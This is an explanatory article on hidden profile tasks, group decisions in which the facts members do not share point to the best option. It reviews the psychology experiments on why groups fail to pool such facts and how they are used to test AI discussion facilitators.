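# Hidden profile tasks as a test of AI that surfaces unshared information in groups

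## What is a hidden profile task?

A hidden profile task is a group decision in which the facts known to everybody favour a worse option, while the full set of facts, spread across the members, favours a better one. The group can find the better option only if people tell each other what they alone know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, introduced the design to social psychology when they asked small groups of students to pick a candidate for student body president. Stasser named it three years later and, according to Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, chose the name because the best option is hidden from each member before the discussion. Psychologists have since used these tasks to study why committees fail to use what their members know, and computer scientists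 now use them to test AI systems that take part in group discussions.

### Three people and eleven facts

Stasser and Titus explain the idea with a group of three, X, Y and Z, who must choose between options A and B. Eleven facts bear on the choice, all equally convincing. Seven favour A and four favour B, so anyone who knew all eleven would choose A. Before the meeting, though, the members hold these facts:

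| | Facts for A that all hold | Facts for A that one member holds | Facts for B (all hold them) | Balance, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1 | a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 3 to 4 |
| Y | a1 | a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 3 to 4 |
| Z | a1 | a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 3 to 4 |
| Whole group | a1 | a2 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 7 to 4 |

Each member sees four facts favoring B and three favoring the better option, so each prefers B. If the group voted now, it would unanimously choose the worse option, even though every member reasoned sensibly from the facts they had.

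Discussion can correct this. Everyone already knows all four facts for B, so any new fact a member shares must favour A. If each member mentions one of their two private facts, each will know five facts for A and four for B. If they instead spend the meeting on a1 and the four facts for B, the discussion will seem to confirm what everyone already thought.

Facts a1 and b1 to b4 are shared, which means every member holds them before the discussion. Facts a2 to a7 are unshared, so only one member holds each of them. A is the best option, which the full set of facts supports. B is the decoy option, a worse one that members tend to prefer based on what they know at the start. Many tasks also include facts that several but not all members hold, a case that Stasser and Titus leave aside.

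The decision would be easy if the same eleven facts were distributed differently among the members. Stasser and Titus describe three such distributions. In one, everybody gets all eleven facts. In another, each member holds three facts for A and two for B, and in a third, five for A and four for B. In all three, every member prefers A from the outset, so the group can choose it without sharing any information, and we can't tell from a correct choice whether members pooled their knowledge. Only the distribution in the table requires members to change their minds to choose A. For this reason, Brodbeck and colleagues treat the hidden profile as the typical case in which a group can do better than both a lone decision-maker and a simple vote.

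### From the example to a working task

Actual experiments use more options and lifelike facts, and they need a rule for ranking the options, usually a count of each one's positive and negative facts. For the 1985 study, Stasser and Titus had a separate sample rate possible traits and policies of a candidate. They used the ratings to give the best candidate eight positive, four neutral and four negative items, and each of the two rivals four positive, eight neutral and four negative items.

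Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked groups of five to choose a city for a large sporting event. They counted each positive fact about a city as plus one, each negative one as minus one and each neutral one as zero. The three cities scored 6, 2 and 0 on all 30 facts. But on the facts that any one member received, the best city scored 1 or 2, and a weaker city, the decoy, scored 3.

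Some tasks use a process of elimination instead of the count. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) have four people play village leaders who must evacuate by a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. One leader knows that the river stands just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge. The other two leaders each hold a fact about the tunnel, and those facts together rule it out too.

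The two designs differ in how many unshared facts the group can miss and still reach the right answer. With seven facts against four, A still wins if any one unshared fact is never mentioned. Li and colleagues also had a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) write new tasks, and told it to make the answer uncertain if any unshared fact was missing. They then ran each draft with AI agents and kept it only if the agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own. Of 200 drafts, 57 passed.

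Experimenters also differ in what they tell participants. Stasser and Titus warned everyone that other members might hold different information, but Li and colleagues gave their AI agents no such warning. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, told participants that the right candidate for a faculty post was the one with the most attributes rated "exceptional". A group that knows this rule only has to collect the facts and count, while other groups must also work out what matters, and their members may reasonably disagree.

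### What "best" means

In a footnote, Stasser and Titus define the "best" option as the one that most of the group's own information supports, and add that they do not mean it is correct. Suppose there were four more facts in favour of B that X, Y and Z had never come across. B would then be the better choice, by eight facts to seven, but a group that pooled everything it knew would still choose A. The task therefore measures only whether a group makes good use of the information its members have.

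The restriction matters more for questions of judgement, such as who would make a good president, than for questions that the facts can settle. In a 1992 study, *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students read a murder mystery and discussed it in groups. The experimenters led some groups to believe that they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others that they did not, so that some thought they were solving a problem and others thought they were giving an opinion.

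Counting facts to identify the best option also assumes that each fact carries equal weight. A participant who thinks one drawback outweighs five advantages may reject the "best" option even after seeing all the facts, and would be marked wrong. Alsobay and colleagues checked for this by asking 119 outsiders to rate the facts in their task. For 25 of the 30 facts, fewer than 5% of the raters called the fact a dealbreaker. A simple count is therefore plausible for their task, though we can't conclude that every participant used one.

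### Why the design suits measurement

The experimenter in a hidden profile task sets in advance which choice is best and which facts each member starts with, neither of which anyone can know for certain in an ordinary meeting. A scoring rule determines the best choice, and researchers can check a transcript fact by fact against the list of what each member held. Alsobay and colleagues disabled copying and pasting from the information sheets, so participants had to choose what to type.

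The design also provides two reference points for judging a group's score. The floor is accuracy before the discussion, which shows how often people pick the best option using only their own facts. The ceiling is accuracy in a full-information condition, where every member starts with all the facts. X, Y and Z would each get all eleven. Psychologists often call this a "manifest profile", but Brodbeck and colleagues use the term for any distribution in which members' own facts already point to the best option, even if nobody holds the full set.

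Li and colleagues tested human groups of four on three tasks. Before discussion, 12.5% of individual choices were right. This rose to 38.5% after a chat of up to 15 minutes, and with full information it was 60.4%. After discussion, the groups were still more than 60 points short of a perfect score, but scattered information can account for only about 22 of those points, because people who had every fact also fell almost 40 points short. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between accuracy beforehand and accuracy with full information.

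The ceiling is less fixed than the name suggests, partly because it depends on whether individuals or groups are tested. In the 1985 experiment, 67% of fully informed individuals preferred the best candidate before discussion, and 83% of fully informed groups chose that candidate afterwards. The 60.4% from Li and colleagues is also a figure for individuals before discussion. Comparing a group's final decision with individual choices makes the ceiling look lower than comparing it with the decisions of fully informed groups that also talked.

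Groups that hear all the facts during discussion can still do worse than groups whose members have them from the start. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) estimated that almost half of all groups would still fail if every relevant fact came out in discussion, because people cling to the preference they formed first.

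For that reason, *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) used a different upper comparison, a condition that removed harmful group processes but left individual limitations in place. The lower comparison was the average quality of members' choices before discussion. Real groups performed between the two, and even in the upper condition participants did not always find the best option.

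Groups can also score above the ceiling. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a program that steers discussions among AI agents by choosing who speaks next and what kind of contribution to ask for. Their groups sometimes did better than agents that had all the evidence from the start. A well-run discussion can evidently improve reasoning as well as spread information, so a score above the ceiling doesn't prove there was an error.

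To judge a helper, researchers also need to compare groups that use it with similar groups that talk without it. The difference between the two groups' decisions is the helper's effect, and researchers can use the floor and ceiling to tell whether that effect is large or small for the task.

### What an AI facilitator could do

An AI facilitator, which some researchers call a mediator, is an AI system that joins or watches a group's discussion in order to improve it. Alsobay and colleagues tested a language model that read the group's chat and posted a message every 90 seconds. Its instructions were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a running tally of pros and cons. Córdova and colleagues used a model that assessed, after each message, whether to summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate against an emerging consensus. It stayed silent unless one of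 these seemed useful enough. Neither system had any information about the options beyond what the participants typed.

In the three-person example, a facilitator might notice that Z has written nothing and ask what Z knows about A. If Z replies with a6, the group has gained a fact. The facilitator could also repeat a2 in a summary after X has mentioned it once and the discussion has moved on. It could raise an objection ("You all settled on B quickly. What are the reasons to choose A?"), which might prompt members to recheck their notes. If the facilitator had seen the members' notes, it could post a2 to a7 itself.

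Research on meetings divides such help into two sorts. A process intervention manages how the group talks, through turns, time and summaries, without adding facts or recommending an option. A content intervention adds substance, such as a new fact, a judgement or a recommendation. Asking Z to speak is a process intervention, while posting a7 or advising the group to choose A is a content intervention. In *Meeting Facilitation*, Miranda and Bostrom (1999) found that process facilitation improved how meetings went, while content facilitation made them worse. Better meetings left people more satisfied but had no effect on the quality of what the groups produced.

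The line between process help and content help is not always clear. A tally of pros and cons is process help as long as it only records what people said, but a facilitator that decides which remarks count as pros is judging their content. Devil's advocacy is harder to classify. Córdova and colleagues treat it as process help because their model did not have the right answer, while Alsobay and colleagues count advocating a particular option as content. With only two options, any argument against B is an argument for A, whether or not the facilitator knows which is right.

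Suppose X, Y and Z are about to settle on B, the AI facilitator objects, and they switch to A. The objection may have led them to share a4 and a6, or they may have deferred to the AI and picked the other option without learning anything new. The group scores the same point either way. Whether a good result on a hidden profile task shows that the AI helped the group know more depends first on how reliably groups fail without help.

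## How often do groups fail, and how solid is the finding?

The best-known failure rate comes from a 1985 experiment on choosing a student president. Stasser and Titus put 228 psychology students in groups of four and gave each student written descriptions of three candidates. The full set of information contained 16 facts about each candidate. The students noted which candidate they preferred, handed the descriptions back and listed everything they could remember. Each group then talked until it agreed on a candidate, and the members again recorded their preferences and what they remembered.

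The groups differed only in how the experimenters divided the 48 facts. In the "shared" (full-information) condition, every member read all of them. In the other two conditions, each member read 30 facts, 24 shared and six unshared. Members in the "unshared/consensus" condition saw only two of the best candidate's eight good points and all four of his bad ones. They saw all four good points of candidate B, the decoy, and only one of his four bad ones. In the "unshared/conflict" condition, two members read descriptions that favoured B and the other two read ones that favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected the resulting disagreement to make these groups exchange more information.

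| Condition | Groups that decided | Members who preferred the best candidate, before and after | Groups that chose the best candidate | Groups that chose B | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 18 | 67%, 85% | 83% | 11% | 6% |
| Unshared/consensus | 21 | 25%, 20% | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| Unshared/conflict | 17 | 21%, 17% | 12% | 53% | 35% |

With full information, 15 of 18 groups chose the best candidate. With a hidden profile, 7 of 38 (18%) did. If those 38 groups had chosen at random, about 13 would have been correct.

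Discussion did not bring members' choices any closer to those of fully informed groups. In both hidden profile conditions, fewer people preferred the best candidate after discussion than before it. Even the seven groups that succeeded may not have done so by pooling information, because each happened to include at least two people who already preferred the best candidate. Across all three conditions, 47 groups had a leading candidate before discussion, and that candidate won in 43 of them, so a simple vote at the start would have predicted most of the results.

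Disagreement in the conflict condition did not help either. Those groups chose the best candidate slightly less often than the consensus groups, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Their members were arguing over two inferior candidates, and few had a reason to bring up the best one.

Stasser and Titus did not analyse what the groups said, so they used the memory lists as indirect evidence. If members had passed on their unshared facts, they should have remembered more of the winner's bad points after the discussion, since those were mostly unshared. They did not remember more of the bad points, but they did remember more of the winner's good points, most of which everyone had read beforehand. In the full-information groups, members remembered fewer of the winner's bad points after talking. Stasser and Titus suggested that these members had more facts than they could handle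 and used the discussion to narrow them down.

### "Eight times less likely"

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 studies in a meta-analysis. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared facts, by about two standard deviations, which is a very large difference for a psychology experiment. Later papers usually repeat a different result. As *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites it, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information.

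"Eight times less likely" can refer to a ratio of rates, which compares the percentages of groups that succeed, or to an odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure. The two can differ widely for the same data. Across the 56 decisions in the 1985 experiment, 83% of fully informed groups succeeded, compared with 18% of the other groups, a ratio of about 4.5. The odds of success were 15 to 3 for the fully informed groups and 7 to 31 for the others, an odds ratio of about 22.

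The figure of eight is probably an odds ratio, which meta-analysts commonly use to combine yes-or-no outcomes. If it were a ratio of success rates, hidden profile groups could succeed no more than 12.5% of the time on average, even if fully informed groups never failed. The 1985 groups did better than that, and so did most of the groups in the experiments below. If 83% of fully informed groups succeed, an odds ratio of eight means that about 38% of hidden profile groups do. That is still a large loss, but a ratio of rates would mean only about 10% succeed.

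Lu and colleagues also found two correlations between decision quality and what groups discussed, which Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. Decision quality correlated at 0.56 with coverage, the proportion of unshared facts that members mentioned, but at only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on those facts. A wider meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch in 2009 also linked information sharing to team performance. The correlation with coverage is strong, but it doesn't prove that raising coverage would raise success by a similar amount. Members who already lean towards the best option have more reason to mention the facts in its favour, and their group is also more likely to choose it.

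### What makes the task easier or harder

Results varied a lot across the 65 studies. Lu and colleagues found that the results depended on group size, the total number of facts, the proportion that were unshared, how clearly the right answer could be demonstrated, and how strongly members' own facts pointed to the decoy.

Cruz (1994), in *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*, varied both group size and the percentage of facts that were shared. Forty groups of four and forty groups of eight each made two choices among three job candidates. For one choice, 67% of the facts given to members were shared. For the other, 38% were shared in groups of four and 44% in groups of eight, because Cruz could not find a way to divide the facts that gave both sizes the same percentage. Another 20 groups had full information. The table gives the percentage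 of groups that chose the best candidate.

| Group size | Fewer shared facts (38% or 44%) | More shared facts (67%) | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 60% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Eight | 25% | 27.5% | 100% |

Small groups with few shared facts clearly did best, as Cruz had predicted. Cruz et al. (1997) draw the same conclusion in the published version, *The Impact of Group-Size and Proportion of Shared Information*, and also report that groups that talked longer did not share more information.

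The 60% looks less impressive given what members preferred before discussion. Nearly half the people in that condition already preferred the best candidate, compared with about one in six in the other three conditions. In 17 of the 40 groups, at least three of the four members initially preferred the best candidate, and in seven more groups two did. A vote before discussion, with ties settled in the best candidate's favour, would have given 24 correct decisions, the same 60%. When Cruz adjusted for these starting preferences, the combined effect of size and sharing remained, but it accounted for only about 3% of the variation in decisions, compared with about 10% for starting preferences.

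A lower proportion of shared facts may make the task easier simply because the best option is less well hidden. A success rate of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing which option members preferred before the discussion.

The evidence on group size is mixed. When the same facts are divided among more people, each member starts with fewer of them and more people have to speak up. Sharika and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as finding that larger groups spend more of their discussion on shared facts. In Cruz's data, groups of eight did worse than groups of four when few facts were shared, but somewhat better when many were. Nicholson and colleagues list a 1989 experiment by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna, which varied both group size and the amount of shared information, among the attempts that improved neither information exchange nor decisions. Sharika and colleagues analysed 44 groups of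 three to six people. The groups that chose correctly had 4.6 members on average and the others 4.7, but a range of three to six is too narrow to support conclusions about a committee of twelve.

**Information load.** More facts mean more to remember, at least when the experimenter takes the papers away before the discussion, as in the studies by Cruz and by Stasser and Titus. Cruz's fully informed participants read 36 facts and could list about 21 shortly afterwards, including the ones they got wrong. If the only person who read an unshared fact forgets it, nobody else can supply it. Sharika and colleagues let people make notes for use in the discussion, and Alsobay and colleagues, whose groups typed their messages, gave each person only 14 or 15 facts. An AI facilitator that reminds people to check their notes can only help in studies that let them keep notes.

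The **number of options** sets the success rate a group could reach by guessing, which is 50% with two options and 33% with three. Groups still fail when there are only two. According to Cruz, Boster, Hale and Mongeau (1990) repeated the student president study with two applicants for an assistant professorship and no neutral facts. Their groups failed much as the original ones had, except when the experimenters made the task more attractive, and then 60% chose correctly. A third option does not always make the task harder. In Cruz's experiment, only one of the groups that chose wrongly picked the third candidate, so in practice most groups were choosing between two.

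Groups may overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe that the evidence can settle the question. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* used a murder mystery based on this idea. Sharika and colleagues strongly encouraged this belief by telling participants that only one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally. Of their 44 groups, 23 (52%) chose correctly. This is almost three times the 1985 rate, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole increase to the instructions.

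At the low end, Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which only 7% of the groups that began by exchanging preferences found the best option. Success rates without AI range from 7% to 60%, so it makes little sense to compare an AI-assisted group's score on one task with an unassisted group's score on another.

### Where the evidence is weak

Most participants have been students who earned course credit for choosing among imaginary candidates, and they may not have tried hard. Financial incentives alone do not seem to fix the problem, since groups that received them in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* still chose the inferior option most of the time. In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1996), teams of three physicians given hypothetical cases were more likely to discuss shared facts than unshared ones, and they brought up the shared facts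 earlier. Business executives also mentioned more shared than unshared facts in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*. These two results support the idea that professionals also favor shared information in discussion, but they don't show how often this leads to the wrong decision.

Small samples are a more serious problem. A group of four people gives one decision, so even an experiment with hundreds of participants can have few data points per condition. In the 1985 consensus condition, 5 of the 21 groups succeeded, which by a standard calculation is compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 45%. The gap between hidden profile and full-information groups was large enough to detect even with so few groups. Differences between two kinds of hidden profile group, or between groups with and without a facilitator, are usually smaller, so detecting them takes many more groups.

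Small samples also make publication bias more worrying. If researchers mostly publish experiments in which groups fail badly, a meta-analysis will overstate the failure. Such a bias probably did not create the whole effect, since separate teams have found it with different tasks and it was very large in the first experiment. The exact size is less certain, so "eight times" is a rough figure.

The option designated as best may not really be best. Some of the fully informed students who rejected the best candidate in 1985 may have misread or forgotten facts, but others may have weighed them differently. The neutral facts are a particular weak point, because each rival had four more of them than the best candidate. He beats each rival by four points if neutral facts count for nothing, as is usual. His lead shrinks to two if readers see each neutral fact as half a good point, and all three candidates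 tie if they see it as a full one. Outsiders who rated the facts for Alsobay and colleagues did see some of the supposedly neutral ones as leaning positive. They also disagreed about what was disqualifying, and 17% called past complaints about noise from large events a dealbreaker.

Cruz's task looks much better by this standard. When people had full information, 90 per cent of their individual choices before discussion were correct, and every group chose the best candidate. So disagreement about values can explain little of why groups with a hidden profile failed on that task.

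Researchers also choose their tasks so that groups will fail, as Li and colleagues did when they screened their drafts. This is sensible, because a task that everyone solves can't be used to test a remedy, but it means we can't infer the failure rate of ordinary committees from these experiments. A hiring panel may seldom face a hidden profile at all, and when it does, the facts may not be arranged so neatly against the best candidate. The experiments do show that when the facts are arranged that way, people who are free to tell each other everything often leave out what only they know.

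## Why do privately held facts stay out of the discussion?

A group can leave most of its unshared facts unmentioned even if nobody hides anything and everyone treats all facts alike. If four people know a fact, any of them can bring it up, but if only one person knows it, the group depends on that person to mention it. Stasser and Titus included this idea in the biased sampling model they proposed with their 1985 experiment. They added that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Other researchers have since suggested social approval, silence, early agreement and faulty memory as causes. An AI facilitator would have to deal with each of these differently.

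### More holders, more chances

Suppose each person who holds a fact mentions it with probability p, regardless of what the others do. If n people hold the fact, the probability that none of them mentions it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that it comes up at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a group of four with p = 0.3, an unshared fact has a 30% chance of coming up, while a shared fact has a chance of 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. The gap depends on p:

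| Chance that a given holder mentions the fact (p) | Unshared fact comes up | Shared fact comes up (four holders) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 34% | 24 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 76% | 46 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | 44 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 99% | 29 |
| 0.9 | 90% | almost 100% | 10 |

A gap of this size is enough to produce the wrong decision. In the 1985 consensus condition, the best candidate had eight unshared good points and four shared bad points, while B, the decoy, had four shared good points and four unshared bad points. With p = 0.3, a group would on average mention 2.4 good points and 3.0 bad points about the best candidate, and 3.0 good points and 1.2 bad points about B. Members who counted those facts fairly would choose B. This bias would arise even if nobody withheld facts on purpose, as some people in real committees do.

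The formula assumes that holders act independently, which is only roughly true, because people tend to remember the same striking facts and forget the same dull ones. If half the facts have p = 0.6 and nobody ever thinks of the other half, the average is still 0.3 and unshared facts still come up 30% of the time, but the figure for shared facts falls from 76% to 49%. Having four holders doesn't help much if all four overlook the same facts. Shared facts still have an advantage, but it is smaller.

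Experiments have repeatedly found this imbalance. Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys (1994), in *Information sharing in decision-making groups*, had groups of three choose a teacher for an introductory psychology course, and the groups discussed much more of their shared information than of their unshared information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same pattern in groups of three working out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended on how much unshared information they discussed, but not on how much shared information they discussed.

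To counter this bias, an AI facilitator has to raise p for the facts that only one person holds. Encouraging everyone to talk more raises p for every fact. An increase from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the number of unshared facts that come up, but it adds even more shared ones. A better approach is to ask, "What do you have that nobody has mentioned yet?" A facilitator can ask this without seeing anyone's notes, because it only needs a list of what people have already said.

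### Arguing for a favourite

People also choose what to say based on what they want the group to decide. Stasser and Titus call this a "norm of advocacy", an expectation that members will argue for the option they prefer. Since most members start out preferring the decoy, this norm discourages them from mentioning unshared facts that favor the better option.

The effect widens the gap between shared and unshared facts. In the example above, X, Y and Z all prefer B at first. If each mentions any given fact with probability 0.3, each of the four shared facts for B has a 66% chance of coming up, and each unshared fact for A has a 30% chance. If they instead mention facts for B with probability 0.4 and facts for A with probability 0.2, the chances become 78% and 20%.

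In *The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication*, Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2014) measured how much individuals favor facts that support their own preference when choosing what to discuss. Each student believed they were choosing between two job candidates with a partner in the next room, but the experimenters had written the partner's messages. After exchanging written facts, the students listed what they wanted to discuss next. On average, they picked 13% of the available facts that supported their preferred candidate and 8% of those that did not.

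However, the students did not favour shared facts: they picked 11% of the unshared facts and 10% of the shared ones. This fits the sampling model, in which shared facts dominate because more people can mention them, even if no individual prefers them. But the experimenters had told the students which kinds of information their partner lacked, and members of most hidden profile groups don't know this.

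The same habit appears in real discussions. In *Information, Influence and Technology in Group Decision-Making*, groups of three chose a company to invest in, and one company was objectively the best. Most groups did not choose it, and they mostly presented information about the companies members had preferred beforehand.

A facilitator can try to separate the facts people mention from the option they prefer. It could ask someone who supports B for the worst thing they know about B, or ask everyone to list facts about each option before anyone states a preference. It could also assign each person an option to argue for. *Information sampling and group decision making* (2006) compared an advocacy procedure with unstructured discussion. The advocacy groups discussed more unshared facts but also more shared ones, as we would expect from the formula if the procedure simply made everyone mention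 more facts.

### Approval for familiar facts

The sampling formula covers whether a fact comes up at all. Once facts have been mentioned, groups also return to shared ones more often than unshared ones, and in 1999 Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman proposed a social reason for this in *Mutual Enhancement*. When you mention something I already know, I can confirm it. The fact then seems more accurate and important to me, and you seem more competent. I also feel more competent, because you thought something I knew was worth mentioning. I nod or smile, and you bring up more shared facts.

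In three experiments by Wittenbaum and colleagues, people rated themselves and their partners as more capable after exchanging shared information. The effect did not depend on how much they liked their partner or whether they thought their partner had similar opinions. In *A social validation explanation for mutual enhancement*, Wittenbaum and Bowman (2004) then used two more experiments to test whether people value shared facts because others can confirm them.

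In the first of the 1999 experiments, partners who sent mostly shared facts gave a fairly balanced set, while those who sent mostly unshared facts gave ones that mostly contradicted the participant's preference. Mojzisch and colleagues noticed that participants may have been reacting to the contradiction. They separately varied whether the facts were shared and whether the facts contradicted the participant's preference in three experiments, with 183 individuals, 227 individuals and 123 face-to-face pairs. The table gives average ratings of competence, combining people's ratings of themselves and their partners.

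| Experiment | Facts mostly supported the listener's preference | Facts mostly contradicted it | Facts mostly shared | Facts mostly unshared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (written messages) | 5.79 | 5.26 | 5.73 | 5.35 |
| 2 (written messages, clearer facts) | 6.18 | 5.62 | 5.86 | 5.92 |
| 3 (face to face) | 3.94 | 3.62 | 3.74 | 3.82 |

Supporting the listener's preference raised the ratings in all three experiments. Whether the facts were shared made a small difference in the first experiment and none in the other two. In both written experiments, participants also gave warmer feedback to partners who had sent mostly unshared facts, the opposite of the 1999 theory's prediction.

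In the second experiment, Mojzisch and colleagues tested whether approval changes what people say next. Praise or criticism for sending shared facts had no effect on what participants planned to discuss. Feedback about preferences had an effect only when the partner favoured the other candidate. If the partner welcomed facts that supported the partner's own choice, participants planned to raise 13% of those facts and 6% of the opposing ones. If the partner wanted to be challenged, they planned to raise 5% of the supporting facts and 15% of the opposing ones. This comparison involved fewer than 60 people and measured what they planned to say, not what they said, so it is only modest evidence that approval shapes a discussion.

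In a hidden profile task, the facts that support most members' preferences are largely shared. Someone who mentions a fact in favour of the decoy is therefore likely to get approval, whether listeners approve because they already know the fact or because it agrees with what they already think. The evidence for the second explanation is stronger.

An AI facilitator should therefore show approval when someone shares a new fact, especially an unwelcome one. It could thank Z for a6, restate it and ask whether Z has anything similar. A chatbot that responds warmly whenever someone agrees with the emerging view would instead encourage people to conform.

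### Silence and early agreement

Approval probably matters most to people who are unsure of their standing. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* argues that experts, leaders and other high-status members don't need to prove their competence by repeating shared facts, and that they mention unshared facts more often. A junior member has less freedom to bring up such facts and may say nothing.

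When a group member stays silent, the discussion is much more likely to miss that member's unshared facts than the shared ones. Suppose each member of a group of four has a probability p = 0.3 of mentioning any fact they know. If one member never speaks, the chance that a shared fact comes up drops only from 76% to 66%, but the chance for each of that member's unshared facts drops from 30% to zero. The others cannot make up for this by speaking more, because they have never seen those facts.

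Unequal speaking time is not a reliable sign that facts are going unshared, because a member can report every important fact they have in two turns or repeat the same point in ten. *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) describes a 1981 experiment by Isenberg in which time pressure changed how evenly members took turns but not how efficiently groups decided. A facilitator that prompts quiet members should ask them for facts, because a question like "Do you agree, Z?" can be answered without sharing any.

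Groups can also stop before anyone mentions the unshared facts. In the three-person example, each member holds seven facts, of which five are shared and four favour B. If someone opens with a fact picked at random, it has a 71% chance of being shared and a 57% chance of favouring B. After a few such remarks, the members may see that they agree and feel that there's nothing left to discuss. Groups that begin by exchanging preferences can reach that point before mentioning any facts. The 7% success rate described earlier came from groups that began that way.

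Bowman's own experiment shows that a short discussion can lead to worse decisions. He asked 118 groups of three students to choose between two fictional cholesterol drugs. He told half of the groups that the fastest to choose correctly would enter a prize draw, and told the others to take their time. The hurried groups talked for under four minutes on average and 27% chose the better drug, compared with about twelve minutes and 45% for the others. Members of the hurried groups also reported concentrating more on facts that everyone knew, but Bowman did not code the conversations to confirm this.

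In Cruz's experiment, groups that talked longer were no more likely to choose correctly. A facilitator that detects early agreement should therefore do more than delay the vote. It could ask each member to name one fact that nobody has mentioned, or to confirm that they have none. This adds a minute or two to the discussion, even when the early agreement was right.

### What memory explains

All of this assumes people remember what they read, which is doubtful when they have had to hand back their papers. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes examined the role of memory in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the study described earlier in which most groups failed the task despite cash incentives.

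One experiment replaced descriptions of political candidates with plain ratings. A participant might see that a candidate was "positive" on work experience and "negative" on military service. Each member earned $1 for every positive rating of the candidate their group chose and lost 50 cents for every negative one, so everyone had a financial reason to prefer the same candidate. Groups of four had five minutes to talk and received a blank checklist of all 16 characteristics, along with the payment formula.

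In the first experiment, 24 students completed five rounds in changing groups, and each saw 10 of the 16 ratings for each candidate. In the first three rounds, they handed in their information sheets before the discussion, and only 2 of 18 groups (11%) chose the best candidate. In the last two rounds, they kept their sheets, and all 12 groups chose the best candidate.

Memory alone could account for the failures. Without their sheets, the students could correctly recall only about a third of what they had read. Lightle and colleagues used the sampling formula, with p as the chance of remembering a fact, and found that each student in a typical round would have had to remember at least 58% for the group to have an even chance of success. That much was needed even if students mentioned everything they remembered and weighed it fairly.

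The second experiment made the task easier to remember by reducing the number of characteristics per candidate to seven, of which each of the 32 students saw four. After handing in their sheets, the students correctly recalled 85% of the ratings on average. If they had shared everything and made no mistakes, the groups should have succeeded 78% of the time. They made the correct decision in 14 of 40 cases (35%), about what random guessing would give.

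The groups filled in 60% of the checklists completely, and 93% of the groups chose a candidate whose checklist total was the highest or tied for highest. Lightle and colleagues therefore ruled out early agreement and reluctance to share as the main causes. The totals were wrong because people had misremembered 13% of the ratings, for example by recalling a negative as a positive.

Three other people could correct a member who misremembered a shared fact, and groups corrected 124 of 141 such mistakes (88%). Most of these corrections helped the decoy, because the shared facts favoured it. Nobody else could tell when a member misremembered an unshared fact. Members' memories can conflict only on shared facts, which may also help explain why groups spend so much time on them.

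Lightle and colleagues estimated that correcting mistakes about unshared facts could have led the group to the best candidate in 21 of the 26 failures. If groups had corrected those mistakes at the same 88% rate, about 67% of all decisions would have been right. Other flaws in memory mattered much less. Accounting for differences in how much people remember lowered the predicted success rate only from 78% to 77%. People were worst at remembering bad points about the candidate they preferred, but removing that bias would have raised the actual success rate from 35% to 40.5% at most.

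These figures come from small groups of students who made repeated decisions, so 40 decisions provide less information than one decision from each of 40 separate groups would. Bare ratings may also be easier to mix up than meaningful descriptions. Lightle and colleagues reply that misjudgements may be even more common with real descriptions, but their comparison depends on an assumption they call extreme.

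An AI facilitator that sees only the conversation cannot correct a mistake about an unshared fact. It could make things worse by repeating the mistake in a summary, where it would look like something the group had established. It could instead ask the speaker to check the original document. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* suggests giving the same information to more than one person. If each person who holds a fact has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it, adding a second holder raises the chance that the group hears it from 30% to 51%. The second holder can also catch errors.

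### Groups that kept their notes

Memory is not the whole problem, because groups have often failed even when members could consult their notes. All 12 groups in the first of those experiments succeeded with notes, but according to Bowman, Hollingshead found in 1996 that groups with access to their information mentioned more shared and unshared facts without making better decisions.

Bowman tested this with his 118 groups. Some groups discussed the drugs from memory, and some kept their information sheets. In others, each member received a sheet on which Bowman had underlined the facts that only that member held, and he told them what the underlining meant. The table gives the percentage of groups that chose the better drug.

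| | From memory | With sheets | With unshared facts underlined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried groups | 19% | 23% | 43% |
| Unhurried groups | 20% | 45% | 71% |
| All groups | 19% (6 of 31) | 34% (20 of 59) | 57% (16 of 28) |

Two-thirds of the groups with ordinary sheets still chose the wrong drug. They did better than the groups that relied on memory, but the difference could be due to chance. Groups whose unshared facts were underlined did clearly better than both. The underlining may have shown people which facts the others needed, or the explanation that came with it may have sounded like an instruction to share them.

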